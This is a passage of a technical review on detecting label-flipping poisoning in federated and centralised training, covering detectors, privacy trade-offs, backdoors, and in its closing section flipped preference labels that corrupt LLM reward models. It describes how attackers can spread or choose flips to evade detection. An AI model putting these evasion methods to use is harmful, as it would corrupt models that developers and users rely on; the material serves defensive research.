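If 100 of the client's 1,000 examples are dogs, five flips mislabel 5% of its dogs. Even if every client mislabelled the same share, 95% of all dogs would keep the correct label, and a simple classifier would still classify them as dogs. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, a single client that relabelled 31 circles had no measurable effect. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites work in which averaging diluted mislabelled data enough to make the attack largely ineffective.

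Five flipped labels can sometimes do harm. A large network that memorises individual labels might misclassify a few per cent of dogs. If the five flips cover most of the examples of one rare breed, the model could learn the wrong label for that breed while recall for dogs as a whole barely changes.

*BRFID* (2026) tested label flipping on an intrusion detector that three clients trained on network traffic. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels. The combined model, an ensemble of the clients' classifiers, remained accurate throughout. The attacker's own model was 99.96% accurate without flips, 97.65% with 40% of labels flipped and 84.33% with 60%. A server that tests each client's model would easily notice the drop at 60%. The drop of about two points at 40% might be harder to distinguish from honest variation in a more difficult task, but the attack did not damage the combined model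 at that level either.

### Small doses from many clients

The damage depends on the total number of flips, but how easily a detector can spot them by examining clients one at a time depends on the number per client. Suppose 20 clients each hold 1,000 examples, 100 of which are dogs. If one client relabels all its dogs, its "dog" entry shifts by 22 spreads. If all 20 clients relabel five dogs each, every client's entry shifts by only 1.1 spreads. In both cases, 100 of the 2,000 dogs have the wrong label and the average gradient shifts by 0.005.

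When every client flips the same share of labels, comparing clients with each other doesn't reveal the flipping. The server could compare the clients' average gradient with one from its own clean data, but that gradient also varies by chance, so the server would need about 11,000 clean examples to put the shift three standard deviations from zero. The signature also fades over time. As the global model learns the flipped share, the clients' average gradient returns to zero.

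A server with a good reference can still detect a severe attack when the flips are spread across clients. To mislabel half of all dogs, the 20 clients would have to relabel 50 each, which shifts every entry by 11 spreads. If only ten clients were malicious, they would have to relabel all their dogs.

Some flips are visible but nearly harmless. In *Poison to Detect*, honest clients test the server by flipping labels, each in its own rarest class. A client that flips a fraction α of that class corrupts at most α/K of its data, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the limit is 5%. If such clients hold a fifth of all data, they corrupt at most 1% of the total, usually spread over several classes. But at that 5% limit, a client with 1,000 examples flips 50 labels, so a detector could flag every one of these clients.

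Pooling rounds helps only if the client receives new examples for each round. The chance differences then partly cancel, and five flips per round amount to 3.4 spreads after nine rounds. If the client trains on the same 1,000 examples each time, its chance surplus or shortage of "dog" labels accumulates along with the flips, as unequal data did for MUD-HoG, and five flips per round stay at about one spread however many rounds the server pools.

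An attacker can also choose flips to do the most damage at the least risk of detection. In *Adapt-LFA* (2025), such flips lowered the accuracy of intrusion detectors by 10% to 13%, more than ordinary flips did.

### When poisoned data can match arbitrary gradients

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in one setting, changing training data can do as much harm as sending an arbitrary gradient. Many defences rely on the assumption that sending an arbitrary gradient is far more powerful.

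The setting is personalised federated learning, in which every user n has a personal model θ_n as well as a share in the global model ρ. The system minimises

Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

where L_n is the user's loss on his dataset D_n, and R is a penalty that grows as the personal model moves away from the global one. Each user sends the server the gradient of this penalty, which amounts to pulling the global model towards his own.

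The proof assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a learning guarantee. The guarantee is that a user who supplies enough honest data always gets a personal model close to the one he prefers, whatever the others supply. Under these conditions, if a malicious user can steer the global model to a target by sending gradients that converge, then a dataset exists that brings the model as close to that target as he likes. The reverse also holds. The learning guarantee is the key assumption, because a system that can learn any honest user's preferred model can also learn one that a malicious user has designed.

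This weakens the argument that gradient tampering is too unrealistic for defenders to worry about. Known limits on defences against tampering also apply to poisoned data. For example, every robust rule becomes more vulnerable as honest users' data differ more. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a simple protection. They replaced the squared penalty, which allows a user's gradient to have any length, with a smooth version of the unsquared penalty, which keeps the length below a fixed limit. This prevented attackers from moving the model arbitrarily far.

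The theorem assumes the attacker can invent an entire dataset, with any inputs and labels and as many examples as he needs. It also covers only the final model. The poisoned dataset need not produce the same updates as the gradient attack in any particular round, so the theorem doesn't show that the poison would escape a detector.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, dropped the convexity condition and tested neural networks on CIFAR-10. Their poisoned examples were designed to imitate known gradient attacks. In the worst case, poisoning 1% of the data reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. Some attacks also succeeded against multi-Krum. Overall, poisoned data were less effective than the gradient attacks they imitated, because not every gradient can come from a real image and label.

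This attacker had even more freedom than the one in the theorem. He knew the model's weights, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule, had a separate dataset similar to the training data, and could choose new images and labels at every iteration. A client that relabels its dog images once and then trains normally uses none of these advantages.

Neither result proves that label flips alone can imitate any update. With the inputs fixed, a client with n examples and K classes has only Kⁿ possible labellings, and each gives one gradient. Those gradients also lie in a restricted region. The output layer in the sketch experiment has 12,810 parameters, but relabelling 1,000 sketches in ten classes can move its gradient in at most 9,000 independent directions, and only by a limited distance. Within these limits, an attacker may still find flips that do more damage or attract less attention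 than relabelling a whole class.

### Updates also reveal private labels

Letting the server see each update can compromise honest clients' privacy. A negative bias gradient for a class shows that the class occurs among the client's labels, so a server that uses this rule to help detect relabelled dogs can also learn which clients have data labelled as dogs. If the classes are diagnoses, the labels may be the most sensitive part of the data.

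In October 2026, Perifanis and Pavlidis tested how well averaging hides the class signatures in client updates. Ten clients held four to eight sketches each, none of them T-shirts or donuts. After one training step, the server received only the change in the global model. It estimated how many sketches of each class the clients had used by finding the mixture of typical class gradients, computed from public sketches, that best matched the change. An uninformed guess would divide the total evenly among all ten classes.

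| Clients averaged | Sketches | Labels recovered | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

With five or more clients, the server would have done better by guessing. With one client, it did only slightly better than guessing, getting seven of eight labels right instead of 6.4. Guessing works well here because the clients' labels were spread almost evenly over eight classes.

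Averaging still left some information visible. With two or more clients, the server never assigned a sketch to either of the missing classes, so it could tell which classes were present more reliably than how often they occurred. The method relied on typical gradients, which fitted the clients' unusually difficult sketches poorly, so a better method might recover more. Labels should be harder to infer when a client takes many training steps, because its update is no longer a simple multiple of one gradient.

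Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In a simple version, every pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. This protection assumes that the server follows the protocol. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* shows that a dishonest server can recover individual clients' labels from the sum by sending out specially designed models.

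The protection prevents the server from comparing clients, which nearly all the detectors depend on. If one of 20 clients relabels all its dog examples, the average still shifts by 0.005, but the server can't tell which client caused it. The server could still detect the attack by comparing the average with clean data or testing the global model on each class.

### Testing clients in groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from medicine, where laboratories run fewer tests by mixing samples from several patients. The server places clients in overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group, so it has access to group totals but not individual updates.

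In a small example with five clients, one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and another contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the second group tests positive, the first group's negative result rules out client 2, so client 3 or client 5 must be malicious. More groups would narrow this down. Real tests make mistakes, so the server uses all the results to calculate the probability that each client is malicious.

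The server measures how well each group's combined model performs on a small validation set and uses principal component analysis to reduce the model's fully connected layer to one number. It then clusters the groups by these two values and treats the cluster with the best average performance as clean. The server chooses the number of clusters from the data, so if the groups are all alike, it can put them in one cluster and exclude nobody.

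The server may be able to add and subtract group totals to isolate the total for a set of clients smaller than any group. If the smallest set it can isolate has r clients, the privacy protection equals that of secure aggregation with r clients. In the example, r is 3, but it would be 5 if the server saw only one total for all clients.

Grouping clients also dilutes the signature. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples per client, twenty flips shifted one client's entry by 4.5 spreads. Averaging that entry with those of four honest clients divides the shift by 5 but the spread by only √5, so the shift falls to 2 spreads. Larger groups therefore make small doses harder to detect, although they protect honest clients better.

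The method fails when too many clients are malicious, because the server flags every client if every group tests positive. In the five-client example, a single malicious client contaminates both groups only if it is client 2, but with two malicious clients, eight of the ten possible pairs contaminate both.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT against targeted label flipping on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients. It found the malicious clients with few misses and false alarms, and after 30 rounds the attack succeeded much less often than under a defence based on the geometric median. FedGT adds only modest communication because the server needs the group totals in just one round. It suits federations of up to about 50 organisations better than millions of phones. The server also needs some clean data for validation.

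### Applying the same rules to encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, a defence that uses this method to compute similarities between encrypted updates and weights clients based on the results.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adapts Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust to work on encrypted updates. Each client encrypts its update and divides the parameters among several servers. All clients' values are multiplied by the same secret random factor. The servers jointly decrypt only intermediate results, such as distances between updates, which are all scaled by the same proportion. Krum uses only the order of these distances, so it selects the same client as it would without encryption. The servers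 also check each other's calculations, and at least one of them must be honest.

The table gives the communication cost in gigabytes with two servers and 100,000 parameters. The norm check limits only the length of updates.

| Clients | Norm check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
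| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Krum requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of clients. The figure for 200 clients may be too low, since doubling the number of clients from 100 to 200 quadruples the pairs but only doubles the reported computation.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the encrypted rules kept accuracy near 90% with up to 40% of clients malicious. The attackers planted backdoors or tampered with their updates, so these results don't cover label flipping. Encryption doesn't change the rules, so Krum should be as poor at detecting flipped labels as it is without encryption. FLTrust takes less computation and is better supported by the evidence on label flipping.

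The masking may not fully protect clients' labels. In the FLTrust version, the servers multiply each client's parameters by the secret factor and by the corresponding values of the server's own update, then decrypt the result. The servers know that update, so they could divide by it wherever it isn't zero and recover the client's update up to one unknown factor. If that factor is positive, every sign stays the same, including the signs of the bias updates that can reveal the client's labels.

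*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), a follow-up to FLAegis, redesigns the aggregation rule to work with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The new rule classified every client correctly under label flipping. It did worst against one form of direct tampering, where detection accuracy fell from about 91% when 10% of clients were malicious to 81% when 40% were.

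### Noise from differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that an observer can learn very little about whether any one example was in the training data. Flipping a label changes one example, so the same noise also hides a small number of flips. The privacy guarantee weakens as more examples change, so large numbers of flips are easier to see.

If each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the bias entry in the earlier example, the total spread rises from 0.0045 to about 0.0205, and the shift caused by twenty flips falls from 4.5 spreads to one. An attacker would have to relabel about 62 examples to shift the entry by three spreads. Averaging nine rounds would reduce the noise and raise the shift from twenty flips to 2.5 spreads, but each additional round also reveals more about honest clients.

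Batista, Bastos and colleagues, in *Detecção e Mitigação de Ataques de Inversão de Rótulos em Modelos Compactados*, tested whether label flipping could still be detected under FedSketch, which compresses each client's weights into a randomised summary and adds noise. They used ten clients and the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST datasets, and the malicious clients flipped the labels of every class. K-means identified a single malicious client in all 25 rounds without FedSketch, but clustering no longer worked with FedSketch because the summaries were scattered at random.

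Their solution is for clients to send the output-layer weights separately, apparently without noise. The server adds up each client's distances to all the others and flags totals that are far from the median:

score = (client's total − median total) / median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the totals from their own median. The server treats a client with a score above 5 or below −5 as malicious and leaves it out of the round's average.

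With one malicious client on MNIST, the method identified it in every round and raised two false alarms over the whole run. With three, it missed some in two of the 25 rounds, but accuracy stayed at about 98% in the others. Without detection, final accuracy was roughly 70%. With four, the method missed many and training became unstable. On Fashion-MNIST with four malicious clients, accuracy was lower with the method than without it.

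A simple calculation explains the decline. Suppose that m of n clients are malicious, the two groups lie a distance d apart, and differences within each group are negligible. Each malicious client then has a total of (n − m) · d, and each honest client has a total of m · d. The gap is (n − 2m) · d. For ten clients, it falls from 8d with one attacker to 4d with three, 2d with four and zero with five.

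The privacy of this solution is doubtful. Batista and colleagues argue that the last layer contains too little information to expose sensitive data, but Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered labels from that layer. In the earlier example of a batch with five sketches, they identified all five classes, though only after choosing a suitable setting for their method. Adding noise to the last layer would protect honest clients better but make flipped labels harder to detect. The server must also trust that the layer it inspects belongs to the compressed model it averages, since a dishonest client could send a different layer. Batista and colleagues suggest digital signatures as a future remedy.

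## Centralised training: finding flipped labels in gradients and weights

A trainer who holds all the data can score each example separately, so a flipped label can stand out even if averaging would hide it in a client's update. But some examples with unflipped labels look just as suspicious, and the trainer must take the time to check them or discard them.

### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

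Early work on label flipping attacked support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary between two classes. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Biggio and colleagues (2011) poisoned SVMs with random and adversarially chosen flips, and the adversarial flips could harm even learners trained to be robust. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) also studied label-flipping attacks on classifiers. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) added two ways to choose which labels to flip. One treats labels as continuous numbers and adjusts them to raise the test error, and the other searches for sets of flips that do more damage together. The attacker in that paper knows the whole system and all the training data.

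An SVM's usual loss shows why the choice matters. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the model gives the example a score f,

loss = max(0, 1 − y · f)

A correctly labelled example with a score of 3 has zero loss and no gradient, so it does not affect the boundary. If its label is flipped, its loss rises to 4 and its full gradient acts on the boundary. Flipped examples far from the boundary have the largest loss, but they are the easiest to find because their neighbours all have the other label.

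*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) repairs the data by relabelling examples to match their neighbours. For every example, the trainer finds the k nearest neighbours and the most common label among them. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the trainer gives the example that label.

Suppose k is 10, η is 0.8, and an attacker randomly flips labels in a region that contains only one class. If the attacker flips 10% of them, the rule corrects about 93% of the flipped examples, but at 30% it corrects only 38%. At 70%, the rule gives the wrong label to 38% of the examples that were still correctly labelled. Near the boundary between classes, the neighbours' labels are usually too mixed for the rule to change anything.

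Biggio and colleagues also proposed an SVM that tolerates flipped labels without identifying them. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) explains that this SVM assumes every label flips with the same probability and builds that probability into its matrix of similarities between examples. More examples then help determine the boundary. The assumption suits random errors better than an attack on one class.

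### Loss and gradient length during training

For a neural network, the simplest score is the loss on each example, −log p(label). The length of the output-layer weight gradient is a close relative:

gradient length = ‖p − y‖ · ‖a‖

where p − y is the error and a the feature vector. Both scores depend on when the trainer computes them. The table follows three pictures of dogs through the training of a ten-class model. Each cell gives the loss and the length of the error. After the first stage, the model divides all its probability between "dog" and "cat".

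| Picture | Untrained | Classes learned | Labels memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog, labelled "dog" | 2.30 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Typical dog, labelled "cat" | 2.30 / 0.95 | 3.00 / 1.34 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Dog that looks like a cat, labelled "dog" | 2.30 / 0.95 | 2.30 / 1.27 | 0.05 / 0.07 |

The flipped picture stands out only in the middle stage, after the model has learned the classes and before it has memorised the label.

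The third picture has a correct label but scores nearly as high as the flipped one. The model has seen few dogs like it, so it makes the same kind of mistake as it would on a flipped example. A trainer who deletes everything with a high loss would also delete correctly labelled examples of rare breeds, odd camera angles and bad handwriting.

### Influence functions

The loss measures how badly the model fits an example, but not how much the example has changed the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this without retraining. They asked how the trained parameters would move if the trainer gave an example z slightly more weight:

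change in parameters per unit of weight = −H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in each direction. Removing z from a dataset of n examples means lowering its weight by 1/n. The loss on a test example z′ then changes by approximately

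(1/n) · g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Koh and Liang look for wrong labels by setting z′ equal to z. This gives the self-influence, an estimate of how much worse the model would predict an example's label if it had not trained on that example. The value is low for a typical dog, because the model can learn the label from other dogs, and high for a dog labelled "cat", because few other examples support that label.

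For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, their formula gives

self-influence = (1/n) · (error)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

where the error is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, as judged by the recorded one. The last factor is large for unusual inputs. Suppose it is 1 for an ordinary email and 4 for an unusual one. Leaving out 1/n, an ordinary email with a flipped label and an error of 0.95 scores 0.90, and an ordinary email with a correct label and an error of 0.05 scores 0.0025. An unusual but correctly labelled email with an error of 0.5 scores 1.0, more than the flipped one.

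Koh and Liang still found more flipped labels when they used influence functions to rank emails by self-influence than when they ranked them by loss or checked them at random. They flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam dataset, trained a logistic regression, and simulated a person who checks the emails in order and corrects any wrong label. They repeated the test 40 times. The model was simple and the flips were random, so the test is weak evidence about large networks or systematic attacks.

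The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is rarely true of large networks. Koh and Liang added a damping term to H for such cases and found that the estimates still matched actual retraining fairly well on a small network, with a correlation of 0.86.

### Self-influence summed over checkpoints

A method called TracIn doesn't need the Hessian, and it uses the whole course of training instead of only its end. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from a single training step. If the program takes a small step on example z with learning rate η, the loss on another example z′ falls by about η · g(z) · g(z′). Adding this up over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, gives

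TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_i · g_i(z) · g_i(z′)

where g_i is the gradient at checkpoint i. With z′ equal to z, the self-influence is

Σ η_i · ‖g_i(z)‖²

In the output layer, ignoring the biases, ‖g_i(z)‖² is the squared length of the error times the squared length of the feature vector. With one checkpoint from each stage, a learning rate of 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the flipped dog in the table scores 0.90 + 1.81 + 0.005, or about 2.7. The typical honest dog scores 0.9, and the honest dog that looks like a cat scores 2.5. The last checkpoint alone would give them scores of 0.005, 0.0002 and 0.005 respectively. Summing over checkpoints keeps the evidence from the middle of training, but it does not separate the flipped dog from the honest dog that looks like a cat.

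Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, an image classifier. They changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that a model trained on the correct labels scored highest, so the errors were plausible. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the altered training labels, so it had memorised nearly all of them. Its test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

TracIn placed more than 80% of the altered examples in the first 20% of its ranking, while influence functions and a third method, representer points, placed fewer than 50% there. All three used only the last layer, but influence functions and representer points worked from the final model. Memorisation may have removed much of the evidence by the end of training, though other differences between the methods could also explain the gap.

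Different checkpoints also revealed different flipped labels. Scores from the 30th checkpoint placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, and scores from the 150th placed more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On MNIST, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn scores than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

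*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a similar recovery rate on easier data. The experiment used a tenth of MNIST, with random labels assigned to 10% of those examples. When the examples were ranked by a self-influence score closely related to Koh and Liang's, over 80% of the mislabelled ones were in the top 20%.

In both experiments, about 8 of every 20 examples inspected had a wrong label. This is a good rate for a person who corrects labels by hand, but a program that deletes the top 20% would lose about 13% of all correctly labelled examples, and the lost examples are not a random selection. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked the original MNIST images, without added errors, by self-influence. Many images at the top were distorted, ambiguous or similar to another digit.

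Gradients with very large norms can also distort the scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which TracIn overestimated the influence of outliers for this reason.

A few clean examples help to separate flips from rare honest examples. Instead of comparing an example with itself, the trainer compares it with a correctly labelled picture of a dog. In the output layer, the dot product of the two gradients is

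(error of z · error of z′) × (a · a′)

Suppose the clean picture has errors of −0.05 for "dog" and +0.05 for "cat". The dog with the flipped label has errors of +0.95 and −0.95, so the first factor is −0.095. The correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat has errors of −0.90 and +0.90, which makes the factor +0.09. The two gradients are similar in length but opposite in sign. If no clean picture resembles the training picture, a · a′ is close to zero and the comparison is of little use.

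*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) used a small, correctly labelled validation set to select the training examples responsible for wrong predictions, and reported that this method was better than self-influence at fixing flipped labels.

### Directions shared by many gradients

An attacker's flips resemble one another, but scores for single examples don't use this similarity. If an attacker relabels hundreds of dogs as cats, the gradients of those examples all shift in a similar direction, and the trainer can find this shared shift even when no single gradient looks extreme. Tolpegin and colleagues' detector applies the same principle to client updates.

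Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned it into a general method:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of every example at the trained parameters, and subtract the mean gradient ḡ.
3. Find the top singular vector v, the unit vector along which the centred gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, train again and repeat.

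Suppose 1,000 examples each have a gradient with 100 coordinates. Without flipped labels, the gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. An attacker flips 50 of the labels, and each flip shifts that example's gradient by a distance of 6 in the same direction u.

The shift raises the expected squared length of a gradient from 100 to 136, but honest squared lengths already vary by about 14, so some honest gradients are as long as flipped ones. Along u, the flipped gradients centre on 6 and the honest ones on 0. The mean of all gradients is 0.05 × 6, or 0.3. After centring, a flipped gradient with no other deviation along u has a projection of

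6 − 0.3 = 5.7

and a score of about 32. The corresponding honest gradient has a projection of −0.3 and a score of 0.09. Honest gradients still vary by 1 along u, so few of them come near the flipped ones.

This works only if v is close to u. The flips add 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 1.7, to the variance along u, raising it from 1 to 2.7. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, chance alone would make the largest measured variance about 1.7, so u stands out.

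If the attacker instead flips the same number of labels at random among ten classes, the shifts point in many directions and their variance spreads over nine dimensions. Each dimension gains only about 0.2, well below the variation due to chance, so v is likely to be mostly unrelated to the attack. Random flips are therefore hard to find as a group, but their losses can still reveal them one at a time, because scoring examples by loss doesn't require the flips to have anything in common.

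Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on the Enron emails with an SVM. With poisoned examples equal to 1% of the data, SEVER's worst test error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for rival methods and 3% without poisoning. The attacker inserted specially designed examples rather than just flipping existing labels.

In the same tests, six of 48 attacks with 3% poisoned examples raised the error substantially despite SEVER. The model had classified some poisoned examples as the attacker wanted, so their loss and gradient were zero. After SEVER removed other poisoned examples, the retrained model misclassified those examples and their scores rose. A third round of removal brought the error in all six cases down to 7.4% or less. Flipped labels that a network has memorised could escape the first round in the same way.

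Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the same score to features instead of gradients. They took all examples with the same label, computed their feature vectors in the trained network, and removed those with the largest squared projections on the top singular vector. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and both groups have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the method is guaranteed to separate them when

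(distance between the two means)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

With ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the means must be about 11 apart. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the scores in the example above separate well at a distance of 6. Small attacks are harder to find, because halving the number of poisoned examples doubles the squared distance the condition requires.

The evidence for this method comes from backdoor attacks. When Tran and colleagues added pictures of planes with a trigger to the examples labelled "bird", the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding cars with a trigger to the examples labelled "cat" raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. They argue that a network learns to represent the trigger strongly because the trigger predicts the label so well. Plain label flipping adds no trigger. If some dogs are relabelled as cats, only the ordinary differences between dogs and cats can separate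 the two groups, and a network that has learned to classify those dogs as cats may represent them more like cats.

### Features that never learned the labels

The October 2026 preprint *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examined FLIP, an attack that changes only labels but chooses them so that the trained network reacts to a trigger at test time. In CIFAR-10, FLIP relabelled 1,500 of the 50,000 training images. The attack is more elaborate than relabelling dogs at random, but in both cases the trainer has to find wrong labels on unaltered images.

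Dey and Islam scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label. They kept this rule fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random flipped example scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For an attack with dogs as the source class and cats as the target class, the results were:

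- 0.546 with features from the network trained on the flipped labels
- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels
- 0.995 with features from the first network retrained on clean labels

The third result is only a control, because a trainer with clean labels has no flipped labels to find. It shows that this kind of network produces suitable features unless it has learned the flipped labels.

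The table shows the share of training images the trainer would have to remove to catch 90% of the flips. A perfect method would remove 2.7%. Activation clustering and SPECTRE, like spectral signatures, look for structure in the features of the poisoned network. The prototype method averages the DINOv2 feature vectors of each class and flags images that are closer to another class's average than to their own.

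| Method | Truck → deer | Dog → cat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the trained network | 31% | 61% |
| Spectral signatures | 25% | more than 50% |
| Activation clustering | 20% | 50% |
| SPECTRE | 20% | more than 50% |
| Prototype method | 2.8% | 6.9% |

After 200 epochs, the network's loss was a poor indicator of flipped labels, especially for dogs and cats. The methods that look for group structure were somewhat better on trucks but still removed thousands of correctly labelled images.

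Detectors with a higher AUROC did not always produce a safer model. Dey and Islam had several detectors each remove the same number of images, then retrained the network. For dog → cat, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype method (0.959 against 0.951), but after retraining, the backdoor still worked on 67.3% of test images with the trigger, compared with 25.7% for the prototype method. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while the trainer removes only the top-ranked images.

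An attacker who knows the detector can also choose flips that avoid it. When the attacker chose dog labels to flip to cat in this way, the prototype method found only 1.4% of the flips. The neighbour rule, which had done worse in the ordinary tests, found 58.5% of them.

Using features from an outside model also has limits. DINOv2 suits photographs of trucks and dogs, but there may be no comparable public model for factory sensors or network traffic. Methods that ignore the labels do not necessarily benefit from outside features. For example, within the target class "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's.

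### What remains in finished weights

Someone who receives only a finished model has no examples to score, and the weights mix together the gradients of flipped and honest examples.

The stand-off calculation for honest and malicious clients gives an idea of what might remain. If all source-class pictures look alike and a share m of them has flipped labels, a simple classifier settles where the source logit exceeds the target logit by

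log((1 − m) / m)

The gap is 4.6 when 1% of the labels are flipped, 2.2 at 10% and 0.85 at 30%. With clean labels, it can keep growing as long as training continues. We would therefore expect the source and target rows to be more alike in a flipped model than in a clean one. But a network that memorises individual pictures may not settle at this gap. The rows for dogs and cats may also be similar anyway because the animals share many features, so it would be hard to tell an attack from a natural resemblance without a clean model trained the same way.

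Backdoors leave clearer evidence in the weights than plain label flipping does. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues found that the output-layer weights for a backdoor's target class are often distributed clearly differently from those for the other classes. Their method needs no training or test data. A plausible reason for the difference is that the target class's row of weights must respond to the trigger strongly enough to override everything else in the image. Plain flipping requires no such response. It also changes the source class's row as much as the target's at each step, so a search for one unusual row may find nothing.

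The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists simple weight statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, norm and rank, that can help detect backdoors. How well they work depends on the network's architecture and on how hard the task is for a network of that size. It is doubtful that these results carry over to plain label flipping.

Plain flipping causes errors on ordinary pictures, so testing the model on a hundred clean pictures per class may reveal the attack with no need to inspect the weights.

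### Flipped preferences in reward models

Many language models learn from comparisons instead of class labels. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from these pairs to score responses, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. An attacker can flip a pair by marking the worse response as the better one.

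*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator who can change only the preference labels, not the prompts or responses. The attacker can also target a single topic, which then serves as the source class. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker reverses preference pairs on a chosen topic, and the reward model learns inaccurate scores for that topic.

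Let Δ be the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one, and let σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is −log σ(Δ) with the correct label and −log σ(−Δ) with the flipped one. Their derivatives with respect to Δ are

correct: −(1 − σ(Δ))

flipped: σ(Δ)

The two have opposite signs and always differ by exactly 1. This corresponds to the change of +1 and −1 in a classifier's errors, but a reward model has a single output, so there are no source and target rows to inspect. The flip changes the gradient of the parameters by

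gradient of better response's score − gradient of worse response's score

For a linear reward model, this shift is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and stays the same throughout training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the same for a simple form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In larger networks, the shift depends on the current parameters.

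Detection is difficult because honest annotators disagree. In the standard model of preferences, an honest annotator picks the better response with probability σ(Δ). The table assumes the scores are right and an attacker has flipped 10% of the labels at random. The last column gives the probability that a label contradicting the scores is one of the attacker's flips.

| Δ | Derivative, correct | Derivative, flipped | Chance of a flip |
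|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 86% |

When two responses are of similar quality, a contradictory label is usually an honest opinion, so a high loss is good evidence of a flip only when one response is clearly better.

A trainer can avoid this by comparing pairs with a clean validation set. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. They based the model on Llama-3-8B, an open language model. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user. They then calculated how much each pair raised the loss on clean validation pairs. To make this practical, they compressed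 each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

The influence scores were better at finding the flipped pairs than several outlier detectors, and better than OpenAI's GPT-4o when it judged the pairs directly. Min and colleagues had chosen validation pairs that opposed the bias they were looking for. For a bias towards long answers, for example, they used pairs in which the good answer was also short. A trainer who doesn't suspect a particular bias would not know which pairs to collect.

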